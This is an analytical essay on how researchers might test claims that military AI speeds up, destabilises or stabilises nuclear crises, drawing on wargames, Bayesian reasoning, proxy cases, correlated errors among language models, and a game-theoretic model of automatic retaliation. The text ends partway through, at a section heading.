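# Testing theories of how AI affects crisis escalation and deterrence

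## What is claimed about AI in crises, and why it is hard to test

Since the 1950s, scholars of nuclear strategy have studied how confrontations between states grow into wars and what prevents this. Many now write about artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use to sort intelligence, choose targets and draft plans. Some expect its spread to make the next confrontation between nuclear powers harder to control, while others expect it to give leaders better warning and more time. There has been no nuclear crisis in which AI made the decisions, so researchers have to test these predictions indirectly. Much of the difficulty lies in judging how far indirect evidence applies to real crises.

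The political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the use of machines for tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. Much of the automation already in nuclear forces is older and simpler, and follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. Machine learning, the method behind current AI, finds patterns in data, and its users often cannot trace how it reached a result. The difference matters for testing because most of the historical evidence comes from the older, rule-based systems.

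### The vocabulary of crises

A crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The standard example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. The Cuban crisis escalated on 27 October, when Soviet officers on the island shot down an American spy plane without orders from Moscow.

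Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. President Kennedy practised it when he announced that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent change what it is already doing. Kennedy tried this too when he blockaded the island and demanded that Moscow remove its missiles.

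Whether such threats work depends on their credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry them out. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to judge whether Kennedy would invade Cuba. Resolve is how much loss or risk a state will accept to get its way. Kennedy showed some resolve by ordering his navy to stop Soviet ships, but it had limits, since he also secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

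Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an opponent has used them. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. When both sides have this ability, a nuclear threat by either is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the state that made it.

### Four claims

Most predictions about AI in crises rest on one or more of four properties: speed, delegation, opacity and reversibility.

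Speed here means how quickly a response follows a warning or provocation. According to the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*, many new military technologies shorten timelines and increase the flow of data, and people under that pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. A panelist at a February 2026 expert meeting, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), said that delay can calm a confrontation, because diplomacy through human channels is slow.

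Delegation means handing a decision to a machine or a subordinate before a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that giving launch authority to a computer can make a leader's nuclear threat more believable, because fear of retaliation will not stop the computer from launching. They think the risks of malfunction and hacking far outweigh this benefit, whereas Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whose proposal they discuss, want the United States to build an automatic retaliation system to strengthen deterrence.

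A system is opaque when its user or an opponent has difficulty knowing what it can do or why it acted. The roundtable's *Introduction* raises the concern that an AI adviser, unlike a human one, may be unable to explain its recommendation to the user. Horowitz argues that nobody can directly observe how much autonomy a system has, and that a state whose software misfires may struggle to convince a rival that the incident was an accident.

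Reversibility concerns whether anyone can stop an action once it has begun (recall) and repair the harm afterwards (repair). Schwartz and Horowitz treat an automated threat as powerful because it can't be recalled, and describe this with the word "irrevocable," taken from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting saw the loss of recall as a danger, and warned that faster systems leave less time for correction.

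### Two camps

The pessimists start with early warning. As Horowitz explains in setting out their case, a program that looks for missile launches in a nuclear attack has to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there are too few real ones. An adversary might hack the program or feed it false signals. If commanders trust it fully, they may assign fewer officers to watch the screens, and those who remain may accept its output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Pessimists often contrast such officers with the Soviet officer who, in 1983, disbelieved a computer's false report of American missiles.

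A second argument is that AI could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. If AI lets one side fight so fast that the other fears losing before its leaders can deliberate, the weaker side may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize its field commanders in advance to fire them. AI that tracks mobile missile launchers and submarines might also persuade a state that it must use its nuclear weapons early or lose them. Some satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a government could mistake an attack on them that was meant to win a conventional battle for the start of a nuclear strike.

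Ordinary errors can set off these mechanisms. The *Introduction* retells an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, triggered alerts across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm that meant war had begun, and an officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Pessimists fear that faster systems would leave no time to catch such a mistake.

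Optimists accept that warning systems make mistakes and see AI as part of the remedy. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a broken sensor. Faster detection might also slow a crisis down by giving leaders more time to decide how to respond to a launch.

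Optimists also argue that states have motives to keep humans in control. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of American nuclear bombers, said that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because of its nuclear mission. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Optimists also doubt that AI can expose second-strike forces, because mobile launchers can move while an attacker is still relaying their position, and underwater drones face hard limits on size, power and communication.

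The strength of the argument from motive depends on the state and the task. Horowitz calls Russia, which has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, "admittedly a large caveat", and he expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer such risks than states that do not. The argument also applies best to the launch decision. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams points out that a leader can keep full authority to launch and still depend on machine-made assessments of what the enemy is doing. It is then unclear what human control means.

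Horowitz thinks both camps could be right at different times. When a technology is new, users tend to overrate it, and automation bias is at its worst. After disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. This plausibly reconciles the camps, but it makes testing harder, because almost any outcome fits unless someone can establish, independently of the outcome, which stage a military has reached.

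### Where AI stands now

Militaries use AI much more in conventional operations than in nuclear ones. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on applications such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The Pentagon applies AI mainly to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force.

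In the air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that fuses data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). One strike that day destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, identifies outdated data in the targeting system as the likely cause and notes that questions about Maven's part in the strike remain open.

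The evidence on nuclear uses of AI is patchier. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting agreed that AI is already used in some components of nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. They sorted the possible uses into eight groups: weapons research, monitoring, advice to decision-makers, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Automated launch authority is the most extreme form of force direction, and they considered some of the other uses, such as weapons research, much less risky. They did not reach a single verdict on whether AI makes the nuclear domain safer. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to detect missile threats.

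### Why there are so few cases

After reviewing both sides, Horowitz concludes that researchers "lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of AI's effect on nuclear stability, because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage. He doubts that the record supports even a weak empirical claim.

More years of waiting may not settle the matter. Nuclear-armed rivals have coexisted since the first Soviet test in 1949, and in those 77 years there has been no nuclear war between states. If the chance of one were the same every year, and each year independent of the last, any annual risk up to about 3.8 percent would leave at least a one-in-twenty chance of 77 years without one. If the true risk were 0.5 percent a year and AI doubled it to 1 percent, the chance of getting through the next ten years without a nuclear war would fall from 95.1 percent to 90.4 percent. Both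 camps should therefore expect a decade without nuclear war, and seeing one would barely help anyone choose between them.

Crises that stop short of war are more common, but few recorded cases involve AI. The clearest came to light in September 2026, when CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Schuler (2026) describes what happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard report format, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product. Aircraft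 were already in the air when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The episode closely fits the pessimists' account of automation bias, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned answered its questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment either. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to a boarding. It is also unclear how much of the error was due to AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts hid their uncertainty long before AI, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while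 seeing less of where the data came from. Measuring the difference AI makes would require knowing how often analysts make such mistakes without a chatbot. An optimist can also point out that human checking worked in this case.

Secrecy makes the sample of known cases smaller and skews it. Many nuclear uses of AI likely run on classified or isolated networks. Incidents become public when they are dramatic or leaked, so the known cases probably differ from routine ones, in which the AI's advice was good or an operator ignored bad advice. Successful deterrence leaves even less evidence because no attack occurs.

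Researchers use several substitutes for direct evidence about AI in crises. A proxy case is an older technology or event that shares the relevant property with AI, such as a rule-based missile-warning computer or a remotely piloted drone. Datasets of past wars and crises let analysts check, for instance, whether faster confrontations more often ended in fighting. In a survey experiment, people read the same scenario with one detail changed at random, so any difference in their answers is due to that detail. Wargames put players in the role of decision-makers and let a crisis develop as they respond to it. In simulations, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take those roles, so a researcher can run one crisis hundreds of times. Formal models are mathematical games between imagined states. They produce no observations, but building one requires a theorist to state what a claim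 about speed or delegation assumes, and the model shows what would follow if the assumption were true.

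## Turning the four claims into predictions that can fail

The claim that AI makes crises faster and therefore more dangerous fits almost any history unless researchers specify what it rules out. To test it, they need an observable implication, meaning evidence they should expect to find if the claim is true but not if it is false. They need a measurable proxy for concepts such as the "opacity" of a missile-warning program, which no archive records. They also need a rival mechanism that predicts a different result, because a result predicted by both mechanisms can't help them choose between the two.

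### Speed

Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, offers an explanation of why a faster warning might make leaders act sooner rather than use the extra time to think. Software can flag unusual military activity in seconds, but working out what the activity means takes much longer. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after the island's new president took office, other governments could read them as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on one reading, so they may send surveillance aircraft first. The rival interprets the flights as a search for targets and takes its own precautions, and each government is then partly reacting to moves it provoked.

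Optimists propose a rival mechanism, in which early detection gives leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, the leader has 22 minutes left. If software confirms the launch in two minutes, the leader has 28. Pessimists can accept this arithmetic and still expect leaders to respond sooner, so the test should measure the time from trigger to response, in minutes for a missile alert and in days for a diplomatic crisis.

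If speed is dangerous, crises with short response times should turn violent more often, and outside mediators should enter them less often. Equal rates of violence and mediation in fast and slow crises would count against the claim. Researchers have to compare crises with equally serious triggers, because an artillery attack draws a faster response than an insulting speech and leads to fighting more often, even if speed itself has no effect. Datasets of past crises contain enough dates to attempt this comparison.

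### Delegation

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier paper on automated launch, traces the argument for delegation to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two mountaineers tied to one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, which raises the risk of a fatal accident, and the other may give in to end the danger. Leaders take a similar step when they hand launch authority to subordinates, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, was designed to pass authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected a nuclear explosion and the link to the leadership was dead. Handing authority to a computer goes further, because a computer has nothing to lose in a retaliatory strike.

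In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue that autonomous weapons also make a state's threats more credible, because they let it project force cheaply and without a large mobilisation. They expect the same weapons to create new openings for unintended escalation.

A target may doubt all of this, because a leader who can secretly switch the machine off has given up nothing, and targets know that leaders like to keep their options open. On a rival account of accidents, automation may prevent some of the fatal mistakes that tired, angry or badly trained people make.

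To test the claim, researchers have to measure two probabilities separately. The threat's credibility is the chance of a launch if the target crosses the line that the threat draws, and the risk of unintended use is the chance of a launch if the target stays behind it. A target might give in because it fears an accident, so a study that records only whether targets give in cannot show that they believed the threat. Survey respondents can estimate both probabilities for an automated and an ordinary threat, and records of accidental firings by older automated weapons provide separate evidence about the risk of unintended use. The claim predicts that both probabilities are higher for the automated threat. The prediction about credibility fails if respondents find the automated threat no more believable, and the prediction about unintended use fails if automated weapons misfire no more often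 than weapons under human control.

### Opacity

A government that can't tell how far a rival has automated its forces may overrate those forces and strike early, or underrate them and push too hard. It may also hold back because it doesn't know what would trigger the rival's automated systems. To find out which happens, a researcher can vary what players know about a rival's AI and record how accurately they judge it and how severe their moves are.

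The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a version of this test in 2023. In the games, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years in national security played the leaders of "Green State", whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how capable Purple's AI was and the other learned that its capability was unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that the players did not know about. It began with a crisis over the ally, went on to a limited missile strike that killed four Green advisers, and ended with conventional attacks on Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields.

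On most measures the groups did not differ significantly. They used similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military tools, chose similar average levels of pressure, targeted similar parts of Purple's military network and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. But in the opening round, players who did not know Purple's capability chose mid-level probing moves 60 percent of the time, against 36 percent for those who did, and wanted more diplomatic contact. In the last round they hit Purple's conventional forces harder, a difference CSIS reports as statistically significant. Not knowing Purple's capability thus seems to have led players to probe and seek diplomacy before the war, and to strike harder once it was under way.

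These results are weak evidence for either camp. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation, so a finding of "no significant difference" could miss effects that would matter in a real crisis. CSIS also reports six main comparisons, and if opacity had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time. No group faced a rival without AI, so the games tested knowledge about AI and could not show how AI itself affects a crisis. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and proposes adding a group that faces a rival without AI.

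Opacity to the user needs a different measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. Researchers could count both kinds of error when people use a program that explains its output and when they use one that does not. If the counts were the same, opacity would be a poor explanation of the errors.

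### Reversibility

Reversibility has two parts, recall and repair, and an action can have one without the other. A commander can order a nuclear bomber home, but nobody can repair a city after a nuclear strike. Most air-defence missiles can't be recalled after launch, but if one hits a drone, the owner can buy another.

Engineers can improve recall. As Mishra and colleagues explain, the Pentagon's 2020 principles for military AI include "governability", which requires designers to build in a way to deactivate a system. This helps only if someone notices the fault in time and can still reach the machine, and it doesn't help with repair. Recall can also be less complete than it looks. A government can bring its ships back to port, but the rival has already seen them sail and may have called up its reserves. RSIS therefore separates internal alerts and reversible readiness from visible movements,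 public statements and promises to allies. Researchers could sort the moves in a crisis the same way.

States risk less by trying an action they can undo. The claim is that they will therefore probe each other more often, but that each incident will lead to less escalation because the victim has lost less. The rival mechanism is that anger builds up over repeated incidents, or that the victim cares more about the insult than the loss. Even if the claim is right, the total danger can rise or fall. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year between crewed aircraft and 5 percent escalate, for an average of 0.5 escalations a year. If drones triple the number of incidents and cut the escalation rate to 2 percent, the average rises to 0.6. If they cut the rate to 1 percent, it falls to 0.3. A study of how people react to the loss of a single drone can measure the escalation rate, but not how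 often states would send drones.

### The predictions together

| Claim | Causal steps | Rival mechanism | Measurable stand-in | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Warning comes before understanding; visible precautions alarm the rival | Early detection leaves more time to decide | Minutes or days from trigger to response | Fast crises turn violent more often and mediators enter fewer of them | Equal violence and mediation in fast and slow crises with similar triggers |
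| Delegation: credibility | A machine does not fear retaliation, so the target believes the threat | The target suspects that the leader can switch the machine off | Target's estimate of the chance of launch if it crosses the line | Higher estimates for automated threats | Equal or lower estimates |
| Delegation: unintended use | An error reaches the weapon with nobody to stop it | Automation removes tired or angry people | Accidental firings per year of operation | More accidents with automated weapons | As many or fewer |
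| Opacity | Rivals misjudge each other's capabilities and act too forcefully | Uncertainty makes leaders careful | Gap between estimated and actual capability; severity of moves | Larger gaps and harsher moves when capability is unknown | No larger gaps, or milder moves |
| Reversibility | Smaller losses make probing cheaper and give victims less reason to escalate | Anger builds up over repeated incidents | Incidents per year; share of them that escalate | More incidents, with a smaller share escalating | No rise in incidents, or an equal or larger share escalating |

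One AI product can change several of these properties at once. A chatbot that drafts intelligence reports speeds up the work and hides where a conclusion came from. If armed forces that use it fare worse in crises than those that don't, the comparison alone cannot show which property caused the difference, so experiments that vary one property at a time have an advantage.

### Which states would take the risks

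Governments also choose whether to adopt AI and what to use it for. Horowitz's main hypothesis in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A state that trusts its missile submarines gains little from an automatic system and would suffer badly if the system failed. But one that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in a surprise attack may accept an unreliable machine, because waiting for a human decision could mean never retaliating.

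Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI for core nuclear tasks. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He also cites Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, but attributes it to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior. Conventional inferiority is a different weakness from a vulnerable second strike, so the Russian case supports the hypothesis only loosely.

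Horowitz himself raises a competing explanation, the type of regime. Autocrats often distrust their soldiers, who might disobey an order to launch, and software reduces the number of people needed to carry one out. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so they fit either explanation. China could be more informative because it is expanding its nuclear arsenal while remaining a one-party state. If the larger arsenal makes Chinese leaders more confident that they could retaliate, Horowitz's hypothesis implies that their interest in risky automation should fall, while the regime explanation gives no reason to expect this.

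For this to be a fair test, researchers would have to establish, before looking at what China automates, how confident its leaders are, for example from military doctrine and internal documents. Counting warheads would not be enough, as the Soviet Union had many thousands and still developed Perimeter. An analyst who explains that case by saying Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond would need evidence of that fear other than Perimeter itself. Otherwise, no case could contradict the hypothesis. Researchers would also have to define "dangerous" integration in advance, for example as removing human officers from early warning, putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or letting software order a launch.

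A confident state taking these steps would count against Horowitz's claim, and so would several insecure states declining to use the technology when they had it. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they keep most of the relevant facts secret, so historical comparison will probably stay inconclusive. It could help to run an experiment in which researchers randomly tell officers either that their country's submarines are safe or that they are exposed, then ask which parts of the nuclear system they would automate.

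### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose a researcher finds that fast crises turned violent more often than slow ones. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much this supports the claim about speed. It needs three numbers: how likely the theory seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence is if the theory is true, and how likely the same evidence is if the theory is false. The revised belief is called the posterior:

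posterior = (prior × probability of the evidence if true) ÷ (prior × probability of the evidence if true + (1 − prior) × probability of the evidence if false)

A reader who starts undecided has a prior of 0.5. If the probability of the evidence is 0.8 when speed is dangerous and 0.4 when it is not, the posterior is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.4 ÷ 0.6, which is about 0.67. The reader should now lean towards the theory but remain far from certain.

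The posterior stays low because the pattern has a 0.4 probability of appearing even if speed is harmless. That probability is high because grave provocations cause both fast responses and violence. If comparing only crises with equally grave triggers cut it to 0.1, the same finding would raise the posterior to 0.89. This is why it helps to spell out the rival mechanism before collecting data.

A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one. With the original numbers, the chance of not finding the pattern is 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false, so its absence would lower the belief from 0.5 to 0.25. Readers with different priors will still disagree after seeing the same result, since finding the pattern would raise a sceptic's belief from 0.2 to 0.33 and a believer's from 0.8 to 0.89.

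A second finding of equal strength would raise the undecided reader's belief from 0.67 to 0.8, but only if it were independent of the first. Ten newspaper articles about the near-boarding of the Chinese ship count as one piece of evidence if they all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources. The probabilities in such calculations are usually judgements, and two honest analysts may choose different ones, but they can at least see where they differ by writing them down.

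Evidence from an older technology should count for less than evidence from AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the older technology works as AI would, and that if it doesn't, the evidence has a probability of 0.4 whether or not the theory about AI is true. The probability of the evidence if the theory is true then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the theory's posterior probability falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

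### When an older case can stand in for AI

The size of the discount should depend on how alike the two cases are. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019), a paper on evidence in economics and public policy, distinguishes three levels at which a studied case and its target can differ. The conditions may differ in amount, as when one watch crew has more training than another. The same condition may have a stronger, weaker or even opposite effect. Or a link in the causal chain may be missing. Khosrowi's example is a programme that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The nets work where people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing.

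Checking for such differences can lead to what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that an AI-run nuclear crisis would resemble the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a researcher might have to observe several AI-run crises, and would then no longer need the 1983 case. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed avoiding this by comparing the two cases only at a late stage through which the whole effect must pass. In his example, researchers want to know whether aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in animals, also causes it in humans. They can compare a late step in how animals and humans metabolise it, without tracing the entire process in people.

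In a false alarm, the equivalent step is an officer's decision about whether to pass the warning on. Researchers can observe officers making that decision with a current AI system in a simulator. Khosrowi cautions that Steel's method works better for explaining effects that have already occurred than for predicting the effects of something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, but no comparable data exist for AI in nuclear crises. For predictions, he recommends testing parts of the mechanism separately and asking the people involved what they would do, although people often misjudge their own future behaviour.

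Applied to crises, this suggests four rules for using a proxy case:

- Name the property that the old case shares with AI, and draw conclusions about that property alone. The 1983 alarm bears on how far officers trust a warning computer, and has no bearing on whether rivals can judge each other's software.
- Test the step closest to the outcome with current AI, in an experiment or a simulator.
- Be readier to carry over the direction of an effect than its size. If people react more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a pilot, they may well react more mildly to the loss of an uncrewed ship too, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage.
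- List the known differences before seeing the results, and state which way each would push them.

Most such lists should include three differences between AI and the older machines. The first is that AI systems learn. When a rule-based warning computer fails, engineers can often find the faulty part or the bad rule. A learned system can fail because a situation did not resemble its training data, or because an adversary tampered with that data. Developers also retrain these systems, so last year's good record may belong to what is effectively a different machine.

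Another is scale. The old cases mostly involve one warning centre or one missile battery, while armed forces can run the same AI in thousands of places, where its outputs may affect one another. Finance may be a better proxy for this than any military case. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) built a game-theoretic model of financial markets and found that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, partly because firms act quickly on the same data and each gains by doing what the others do. This result comes from a model, not from observed crashes. A market crash is also easier to stop than a war, since exchanges can halt trading and central banks can lend.

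Another danger of scale is that many copies of a program can make the same mistake. If three officers check each alarm, and each independently fails to recognize one false alarm in ten, all three will be wrong about only one false alarm in a thousand. Three copies of a program with the same error rate that always make identical errors will all be wrong about one in ten.

Real copies fall between these extremes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical language models bet on questions with two possible answers. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are worth N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would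 be worth about the same. Ten copies trading together did no better than one. The correlation came partly from training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, which raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. When Begin and colleagues compared models from different families, the correlation fell to 0.40, but ten such models would still be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 questions. The two studies measured error differently, and neither concerned missile warning. Begin and colleagues mainly used a small model from 2024 and questions about popular misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from similar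 text.

High correlations also need a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on what an analyst would expect from independent models and which models and questions the analyst includes. An event nobody expected will make every forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. For missile warning, the natural baseline is the human crew, whose members learn from the same manuals and watch the same screens. To know whether AI makes shared errors more common, researchers would have to give officers and programs the same alarms and compare how often members of each group err together.

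## A model of automatic retaliation

Handing retaliation to a computer may make a threat more believable, but it may also make a mistaken launch more likely. Whether the state ends up safer depends on how these two effects combine. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets a researcher include both in one calculation. Zagare and Slantchev explain in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* that such a calculation can also show how much a conclusion depends on the exact assumptions.

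### The threat that leaves something to chance

When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling's roped mountaineers face the same problem, so they step closer to the edge. In 1960 he called such moves threats that leave something to chance. States make them by entering a confrontation or a limited war that might run out of control. Each side then raises the shared risk in steps, hoping that the other will find it intolerable first. Leaders don't have to be reckless to practice this brinkmanship, because they may hate every increase in the risk and still prefer it to backing down.

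The political scientist Robert Powell built formal games on this idea in the 1980s and later explained their logic in plain words in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). At each step a state can quit or hold on, and every escalation creates a risk of nuclear war that neither side controls. Powell measures a state's resolve by the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state knows its rival will accept more risk and gives in at once rather than run a risk for nothing. Crises arise only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks the other will probably quit.

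In these games, a player called "Nature", the game theorist's name for chance, imposes a punishment that no rational state would choose to impose. According to Zagare and Slantchev, Powell agreed in 1987 that this does not really solve the credibility problem, and thought the weakness lay in Schelling's strategy more than in the model. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour later built a rival theory in which only the players can carry out threats, and some of them prefer fighting to giving in. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* proposes human emotion as the source of the element of chance in brinkmanship. An automatic launch system would be another source, though here engineers could at least try to estimate the probabilities.

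### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that they won't get back whatever happens afterwards. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The usual example is a public promise, because voters will punish a leader who breaks it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. In Fearon's game-theoretic models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

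The advantage of audience costs is that a state incurs them only if a rival challenges it and it then retreats, whereas it loses the money it spends on sunk costs even if nobody challenges it. But audience costs can also lead to more wars. Suppose that half of all defenders are resolute enough to fight, and that a third of challengers will attack even a defender who is certain to fight. If defenders reveal their resolve through sunk costs, the irresolute ones concede when attacked, and war follows in one case in six. If audience costs are high enough to bind irresolute defenders too, war follows in one case in three. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result behind this example. It also notes that several studies find evidence of audience costs, but that there is less evidence that these are usually large enough to bind a government.

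Automatic retaliation binds a government more tightly than an audience cost does, because it removes the option to back down rather than penalizing it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, lists it among five tools for tying hands that Schelling described, along with brinkmanship, alliance commitments, small "tripwire" forces abroad and a leader's reputation for madness. Reiter thinks governments avoid fully binding themselves with any of these tools, because a government that can't back out may end up in the wrong war. He finds that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, tried to gain credibility by letting computers start a war.

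Reiter holds that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war to gain leverage. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose study of the Cuban Missile Crisis Powell cites, concluded that officials did consciously use the risk of war to influence Soviet choices.

### A challenge under human control

A small game with invented numbers shows when a defender would be tempted to automate retaliation. A challenger decides whether to challenge a defender, perhaps by seizing territory from the defender's ally. If the challenger holds back and nothing goes wrong, both sides score 0. If it challenges and the defender yields, the challenger gains 10 and the defender loses 20. In a war, each side loses 100.

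A defender who could choose calmly after a challenge would yield, since losing 20 is better than losing 100. Its threat to fight therefore fails a standard test called subgame perfection, which a threat passes only if the player would want to carry it out when the time came. Under human control, however, a leader might retaliate in anger or a local commander might fire without orders, so let the probability of retaliation after a challenge be 0.05. Let the probability of a launch without a challenge be zero.

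The challenger's expected score from a challenge is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Holding back would give it 0, so it challenges. The defender's expected score is 0.95 × (−20) + 0.05 × (−100) = −24, and the risk of war is 5 percent.

Powell defines resolve as the greatest risk of war a side would accept. The challenger would accept a risk R as long as 10 × (1 − R) is larger than 100 × R, so its resolve is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The defender's resolve is 20 percent, because it would accept up to that chance of losing 100 to escape a certain loss of 20. The defender is thus more resolute, and in Powell's game, with both numbers known, nobody would challenge it. It faces a challenge in this model only because its forces create a 5 percent risk of war and it has no way to add more. An alert or a blockade that raised the risk of war after a challenge from 5 to 10 percent would be enough to give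 the challenge a negative expected payoff (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1). Anyone who argues for automation has to explain why such intermediate steps would not work.

Audience costs could also make the defender prefer war to yielding, but they would have to be very large, at more than 80 on top of the 20 it already loses by yielding.

### A visible automatic system

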